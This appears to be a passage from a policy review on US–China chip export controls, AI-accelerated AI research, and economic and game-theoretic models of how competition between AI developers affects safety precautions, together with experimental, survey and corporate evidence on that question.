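- **April to August 2025.** The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April, reversed itself in July and arranged in August to take 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.
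- **December 2025.** Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the computing power of the H20, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Beijing restricted purchases again.

By September 2026, Washington had still not settled whether or how to restrict China's access to advanced chips, which CNAS (2026) treated as an open question.

The strongest evidence that the controls slowed China is the compute shortage that DeepSeek's founder complained about. But Goldman Sachs projects that American AI spending in 2026 will be about seven and a half times China's, which could account for most of the roughly sevenfold difference in compute. The controls may themselves have reduced Chinese spending, since companies cannot buy the restricted chips.

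The export controls' effect on models is harder to see. The Cipher Brief says the controls have "diminishing effectiveness" because China has cut its lag from more than a year to two or three months. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag are longer. A shrinking lag also would not show that the controls had failed, because China might have drawn level without them. The controls also take years to have their full effect. For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023.

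There is good evidence that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by restricting their strongest competitor, Nvidia, which Huawei has since overtaken inside China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* goes further, arguing that computing power no longer seems to limit China. That claim is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek founder's complaint or with Huawei's output, which is tiny compared with Nvidia's. Huawei's progress has also depended on foreign suppliers. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, despite American rules meant to prevent this.

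The controls have probably left China with less compute now and stronger chipmakers later. They may also have changed what Chinese developers work on. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that government policy and constraints on the industry have pushed those developers towards other kinds of progress.

Letting Chinese companies buy all the advanced chips they wanted for a year would be the best test of how much the controls slow them. If the gap in models then shrank quickly, that would show the controls had been holding China back. The H200 decision might have provided this test, but Beijing's restrictions interfered. The best measure of how far China has replaced foreign chips is the number of chips it makes without foreign wafers or memory.

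### What a research feedback loop would do to a short lead

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI sped up AI research. Suppose the speedup begins when models reach a certain level, and the leader gets there four months before the follower. If the leader's research then runs five times faster, by the time the follower reaches the same level, the leader will have made progress that would have taken 4 × 5 = 20 months at the old pace.

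If the follower's research now speeds up by the same factor, it will take four months to cover that ground. The leader is still four months ahead on the calendar, but those four months now contain five times as much progress. The gap in progress grows further if the leader's research keeps accelerating as its models improve.

Copying by a follower shrinks the leader's advantage. The next table shows how much of it remains four months after the leader's research speeds up, ignoring any boost that the follower's own research gets from what it copies.

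| What the follower copies | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Half of the leader's new advances | 10 |
| Every advance, two months late | 10 |
| Every advance, one month late | 5 |
| The leader's current model, by theft | 0 until the leader improves it again |

If the follower copies everything after a delay, the leader's advantage equals the delay multiplied by the speed of research. As research speeds up, the follower must therefore copy faster to keep the gap from growing. A leader that saw this happening would have good reason to keep its best model private, which would prevent distillation and make security against theft much more important.

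*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow until it becomes decisive. This conclusion assumes that few of the leader's advances leak to rivals, and that access to AI is overwhelmingly the most important factor in international politics. Critics of the five mechanisms dispute the second assumption.

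A lead could also grow through the economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models two rival economies. In the model, the leader's better AI spreads faster, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma runs 4,000 simulations covering 20 years, with head starts of three to 24 months. The rivals converge in about a fifth of the simulations, while the leader ends up at least 100 times richer than the follower in about half.

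Longer head starts make the divergence more extreme but barely change how often it happens. The runs that reach the hundredfold gap take about ten years on average, and 96 percent of them include an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma represents as a technology gap that feeds its own growth. Once the leader is five times richer, the follower in the model can restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research. A medium-strength version of this policy prevents the hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one.

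The percentages are not forecasts, because more than three fifths of the model's draws assume an intelligence explosion. Sytsma draws the strength of the technology feedback evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and any positive value counts as an explosion. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that people can control it. Its more useful finding is that the value of a head start depends much less on its length than on whether the feedback is strong enough to widen it.

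### Evidence that the loop exists

AI already speeds up some AI research. The harder question is whether it does so enough for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

return to research × productivity gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

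Each term measures a proportional response. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, which makes this term 1. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and set the last term at about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They roughly estimate the actual figure since coding agents appeared at 9 percent, and they think it is rising.

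The eight-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would double research productivity if each point raised it by 9 percent, and triple it if each point raised it by 15 percent.

Even if the present loop is too weak to sustain itself, it still amplifies improvements. Its strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59, so each improvement leads to another about 59 percent as large. By the time the effect dies out, the total improvement is about 2.4 times the original.

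The threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. If algorithms become only three times as efficient and research effort grows fivefold, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent. Research effort may well be growing faster than it used to, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months.

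The laboratories' own measurements point upwards but are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues report these:

- Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of roughly four times.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

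Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. If coding took 40 percent of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, with everything else unchanged, the researcher would be only about 1.5 times as productive. Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a shortage of this compute limits progress, faster coding will help less, and export controls will matter more because the country with more chips can test more ideas.

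AI might also speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, which would look like the start of an intelligence explosion and then fade. Progress could also stay narrow, with AI becoming much better at improving algorithms but not at running a factory or an army. In that case, AI could speed up its own development without making a lead decisive.

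Rapid AI progress alone would not show whether a lead would be decisive or lasting. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI research. The number is above 1 when improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. It could pass 1 before anyone notices progress speeding up, and progress could also be fast for other reasons while the number stayed below 1.

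Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A more direct test would give similar research teams of equal size the same computing power but different generations of AI. If each new generation raised the teams' output by more than the threshold, and the advances also improved the next model, the loop would be strong enough to sustain itself.

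## When does competition make developers sacrifice safety? The models

Developers may compete for a lead in AI without knowing whether it would be decisive. If the winner might get most of the benefits, each developer has a reason to skip safety work that would slow it down. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this incentive. The models help identify what makes a race more or less dangerous, but they can't measure how much safety real developers give up.

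### How a close rival makes the leader careless

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal AI & Society published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model describes them with a few quantities:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. It lies between 0 and a maximum, μ.
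- Safety, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

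Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its own AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team stays behind if

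(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without giving the second team a chance to overtake, which is *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. The second team would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by cutting safety. The leader takes risks because the second team could build AI first, even though it never does in this model.

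Enmity depends partly on how the winner will share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give a fixed share of its profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. Suppose that enmity is 1, the lead is 0.2 and each firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents. If all the firms pledge half the prize, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 68 percent. If they pledge 87 percent, the leader can be completely safe and still win. It is also better off, because what it keeps and what it donates are together worth 65 percent of the prize to it, whereas without the pledge it has only a 20 percent chance of getting the whole prize.

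The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no firm would have to go first. Making the winner pay would be harder because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

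| Setting | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In all three rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. Cutting safety only slightly improves such a team's chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous without gaining anything. A team that knows a rival is just behind can see that its precautions might make it lose the race.

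Knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the bottom row, where enmity is low and skill matters little. In 2013 the paper called total ignorance a fair description of AI research, because teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today anyone can compare the scores of released models within days, so developers are closer to the last column.

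More teams usually mean more danger. With five equal teams instead of two, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the same change raises it from 12 to 27 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity through joint projects and shared technology.

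*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to this kind of one-off game. It finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, according to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The addition is useful because each new team in Armstrong's model brings its own ability, while real laboratories compete for the same limited supply of chips. If a new laboratory only takes chips from the others, the industry has no more computing power but uses more of it for speed.

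### When a small lead settles the race

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) instead varies how much a lead improves the chance of winning. It models states that race to field a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. Races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of victory. If skipping a test raised the chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent, few governments would think it worth the risk, but many might if it raised the chance to 90 percent.

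Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races. Armstrong's model assumes a maximally decisive race, which helps explain why open information often increases the risk there. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes another danger of secrecy, which is that a state may overestimate its rival and so put too much into capability and too little into safety.

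On his website, Emery-Xu adds that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Armstrong's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a losing country could still have an accident with a system it rushed into service.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safer. A state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. The danger comes from a capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader. To illustrate with Armstrong's payoffs, suppose a laggard has an untested system that would win the race with probability 0.3 and otherwise cause a disaster. Using it is worth 0.3, and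 letting the leader win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the laggard's enmity toward the leader, so the laggard gambles only if *e* is above 0.7. A weaker laggard whose system would work with probability 0.05 gambles only if *e* is above 0.95.

Safer technology can raise the chance of disaster if it tempts a laggard to take this gamble when it would otherwise have waited. Suppose research raises the untested system's chance of working from 30 to 50 percent. A laggard with enmity of 0.6 would have waited before but now gambles, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent. A laggard with enmity of 0.8 would have gambled anyway, so the same research lowers the chance of disaster from 70 to 50 percent.

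The leader can also offer the laggard something in return for not gambling. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides prefer it to a race. When being ahead brings large rewards, however, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

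### Firms that can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so no team can reward a rival for holding back or respond if it doesn't. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety knowledge covers the more advanced firm's technology. Beyond that limit, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits at any moment. Pacing means developing at speed *g*, as fast as safety allows.

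Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race at full speed, their profits therefore grow at α − β, and if both pace, they grow at *g*(α − β). The firms discount future profits at rate *r*. If racing brings a constant hazard λ, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, each firm's future profits are worth the following, per dollar of current profit:

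- both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))
- both race: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing together is worth at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. In the full model, the hazard may rise as the firms get further ahead of safety. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety limit as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

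A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's progress keeps eating into its profits. Slowing down alone pays only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. The two thresholds divide the possibilities into three regions. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1:

| Constant hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What the firms can settle into |
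|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Only pacing |

The middle row is an assurance game, in which each firm slows down if it expects the other to. Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos that they would do this. An agreement could help if each firm believed the other would keep it. In the top row, an agreement would need penalties, because racing is more profitable for each firm even if the other slows down.

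The firms in this model care only about their own profits. They still race at a hazard of 0.3, which means about a 26 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if danger rises steadily as the firms get further beyond the safety limit, they might still race even when safety research is nearly as fast as AI development. A leader that is already far beyond the limit may also prefer to keep racing, because it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up.

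Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that develops a model internally before deploying it can cheat for some time before its rival notices. A cheater that races through a delay of length *L* builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before anyone responds. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is below about 0.6 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Firms can sustain pacing with longer delays when the technology is more dangerous, because the cheater is exposed to the danger too. Evaluators with inside access could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

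### Trusting a rival to stop

In their other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can stop but never restart. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the hazard outweighs the extra profit. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

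This no longer holds if firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped. Suppose progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. If the average delay is more than 15 units of time, the firms may race until disaster, although they might also stop together. With a shorter delay they always stop eventually, but each still prefers that the other stop first, so they may wait a little too long.

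The delay of 15 units assumes that each firm is certain its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also model firms that suspect their rival would never stop. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, the firms always race to disaster. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race forever. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes small.

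Faster news doesn't always help such firms. In the same example, suppose each gives the other only an 8 percent chance of being rational. Even this little trust can be enough for both to stop, because racing is so dangerous in the example. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the two can agree to stop simultaneously. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end an agreement that worked before.

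The result also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems remained dangerous, firms would weigh the extra profit from further development against the *increase* in danger it would bring. A severe but constant danger would not restrain them, and a higher level of danger could even prolong the race, because firms that might lose everything anyway have less future profit to protect.

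### Gan's estimate of the cost of racing

In a November 2026 paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate dates and probabilities for a modeled race between three laboratories. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and compete to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power it devotes to making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also lengthens the period in which somewhat dangerous systems exist.

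The laboratories differ from a coordinated industry in two ways. Each has its own chance of winning a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves that chance. Each also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, because the model divides the hazard equally among three laboratories. Under a common rule, one research share applies to everyone and maximises their joint payoff. The next table removes each difference on its own, then both together through a common rule:

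| Situation | Share of compute on capability research | Time to the final stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

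The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the contest for the prize is removed first, its removal accounts for 91 percent of that reduction. If the laboratories first start taking into account all the danger they create, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because each problem makes the other worse. A laboratory that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to everything it could gain from speed.

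One laboratory's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent while the others remain free to choose, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. The risk also rises with the number of laboratories. Two would spend 11 percent on capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four would spend 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance.

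More safety research lowers the danger, but the laboratories use part of the improvement to go faster. If each had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing laboratories would put all the rest into capability, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. A common rule with the same safety spending would lower it to 4.1 percent. If safety research were instead 25 percent more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent at the original speed, but the laboratories would speed up, raising it to 66 percent. White House Accord audits could therefore reduce risk in this model, but they wouldn't slow the race.

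In Gan's model, open publication would slow the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share the full danger of the advances it made. They would all then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan describes this as an ideal case. In practice, publication takes time, laboratories would keep some work private, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the findings.

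Most of the numbers behind these results are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses how much early arrival matters so that the model reproduces this figure. The model therefore cannot test whether competition makes laboratories move so fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the contest's average share of the reduction falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition makes the model fit the assumed behaviour.

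The 69-month figure is especially fragile because it assumes that available computing power keeps doubling every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over the period, while laboratories use almost none of it to build better models. Investors would probably not keep paying for that growth. The version that limits the delay to a year is closer to what a government might adopt, and its chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

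### When transparency makes a race safer

Armstrong's model suggests that rivals should know less about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's suggests that they should know more, because the two models concern different information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and a close race gives them a reason to cut safety. They choose only once, so they cannot promise to hold back if the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, so each can slow down knowing that it would find out if the other cheated.

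Publishing a ranking of secret models could therefore make a race worse if the firms had no agreement and small leads mattered a lot. Checking whether firms keep to an agreed pace could make the race safer. An inspector with access to both kinds of information could report whether each firm was complying without revealing exactly how close they were. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and firms that don't know their relative positions may suspect the worst.

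Open publication raises a similar problem. Gan's laboratories slow down when nobody can get ahead, but in Armstrong's model a tie is the most dangerous position, because the leader's safety is zero when Δ = 0. Under Gan's ideal, a laboratory gains no lead by working faster because the others receive every advance immediately. If a one-time release brought rivals level and they then continued in private, each would have a chance to pull ahead, which is closer to Armstrong's race.

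### What the models leave out

Safety never helps a firm win in the models of Armstrong, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan. But real customers pay for some kinds of safety, as Anthropic's "race to the top" assumes, so those precautions may put a firm at less of a disadvantage than the models imply. Copying also works differently in practice, because a follower that depends on distilling the leader's AI models slows down when the leader does. A real leader may therefore lose less by pausing than a leader in these theoretical models.

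A disaster in these models also ends the game or destroys the prize for everyone. In reality, smaller accidents could show people that the technology is dangerous while there is still time to act, and could change the law or the public's attitude to the firms. The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. In a real company, investors may want speed while safety staff want delay. The company's government may also block an agreement that the company would accept.

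The most serious omission is disagreement about the danger. Armstrong, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all assume that competitors know and agree on how risky their choices are. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.9 would slow down if its rival did. A firm that believes it is 0.3 expects to earn more by racing, even if it fully trusts its rival's offer to slow down. Better monitoring would not change its decision, although evidence about the danger might.

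## Does competition reduce safety in practice?

Armstrong, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan all assume that developers can gain speed by giving up safety. Evidence on whether competition leads developers to do this comes from a laboratory experiment, strategy games, a survey of experts and the conduct of AI companies.

### A race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development, knowing what the other had done so far. The rules were as follows:

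- A Safe move takes a company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move takes it forward 1.5 steps.
- Unsafe also pays 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival does.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race has nine.
- The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points, worth £2. If they tie, they split the prize.
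- The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. A winner that always played Unsafe faces the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. One that played Unsafe half the time faces half of that. The loser faces no risk.

These rules make a single Unsafe move very tempting. The table shows what a player can expect to earn in a nine-round race and how often the participants played Unsafe from the second round on.

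| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 109 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 103 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 99 points | 56% |

When the maximum risk is 90 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe lose nearly all their potential earnings. But if both are playing Safe, either can raise their expected earnings by about two thirds by choosing Unsafe once.

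Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but there was almost no difference. They also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it didn't.

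The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing how people had played. That group chose Unsafe more often, but it played at a different time and included many more South Africans. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The main findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 70 percent. But Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a different type of regression in advance, one that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. With that type, the estimate is much smaller and narrowly misses the usual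 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057, when it should be below 0.05).

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe, partly because a player can only get ahead by playing Unsafe more often than the rival.

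Players who are behind also have a reason other than fear to play Unsafe. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can collect an extra 1.4 points a round by playing Unsafe, at no risk.

The experiment cannot show that competition makes people act less safely, because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed. A better test would expose both players to the risk in every game but, in half of the games, split the prize equally regardless of who won. If people played Unsafe less often when the prize was split, the contest for the prize would be the likely reason. Fernández Domingos and Han review some earlier experiments on contests that come closer to this test. In those experiments, people often took greater risks when only the winner was paid or when they had little chance of winning, although the effect depended on the details of the contest.

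An AI company also differs greatly from a player with a few pounds at stake. It has a board, lawyers and safety staff who can object to a decision, and it can talk to its rivals. Its options aren't labelled Safe and Unsafe, so managers under pressure can persuade themselves that the faster option is safe enough.

In the experiment, risk-taking harms only the player who took the risk, while a serious AI accident could hurt the public and every other developer. A company that ignored harm to outsiders would therefore have less reason for caution than the participants did. But it would also have a reason the participants never had to help its rivals, whose accidents could hurt it, avoid them. The most useful lesson for firms is that one competitor's risky move may prompt another's, but even that needs to be tested in a new experiment.

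### What experts do in games, and what they expect

Strategy games can include some of what the experiment leaves out, such as secrecy, bargaining and governments. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play two states and two technology companies as AI advances over several turns. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports observations from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Most groups included people who worked in AI or were training to, and four groups came from AI companies.

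In the games, companies nearly always raced each other when research was public. The company teams told governments how much safety mattered but often neglected it in their own plans. Near the end of a game, teams trying to build the most advanced AI either left safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. Some signed agreements to hold back but carried on in secret. But almost every game had at least one team that championed safety, and the games that ended well usually involved coordination between states or a pause before the most advanced stage.

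These games are useful for finding ways in which competition could undermine safety, such as companies waiting for someone else to pay for it. They provide very little evidence of how often that happens in real companies. The findings are based on the recollections of three facilitators, who designed the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions. The facilitators had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments stepped in. Players have no salary or reputation to lose by being reckless, so they may behave more dramatically.

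Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Those who rated "competitive dynamics" gave it, on average, a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. With practical and affordable precautions, the average estimate fell to 7 percent, one of the largest falls for any of the risks.

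The survey cannot be used to judge whether competition makes developers less careful, because the definition that experts rated already included that effect. It described a race to develop and deploy AI quickly, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The estimates are also uncertain because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than most.

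The three studies also have contributors in common. Saeri ran the session that collected the facilitators' recollections, and Han is one of the Delphi study's many co-authors, including many of the experts who took part. The studies' agreement about competitive pressure is therefore weaker evidence than if three unconnected groups had agreed.

### Where companies loosened their safeguards

The companies' behaviour is better evidence because real products and money are at stake. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

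Both accounts could be true. A model that only slightly improves on one already tested needs less testing, and automated tests can cover more cases in a day than people can in a week. But some dangers take time to find, because testers have to learn how to get the most out of a new model. The number of days spent testing matters less than which tests a company dropped and whether those tests would have found anything.

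Worry about competition can also slow a developer down, as it did OpenAI with GPT-4, although OpenAI had fewer close rivals then. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the model's safety documentation, OpenAI gave the danger of a race that lowered safety standards as one reason for the long wait.

Some companies' safety policies let them change their requirements in response to competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's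 October 2024 policy had a similar clause, with a promise to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a company protects few people by making its own model refuse. The argument fails for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first. The clauses also tie each company's standard to that of its least careful competitor. If one developer drops a safeguard and a second relaxes its own in response, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. However, a clause is only evidence of what a company is prepared to do, and lawyers tend to leave room for exceptions in public promises.

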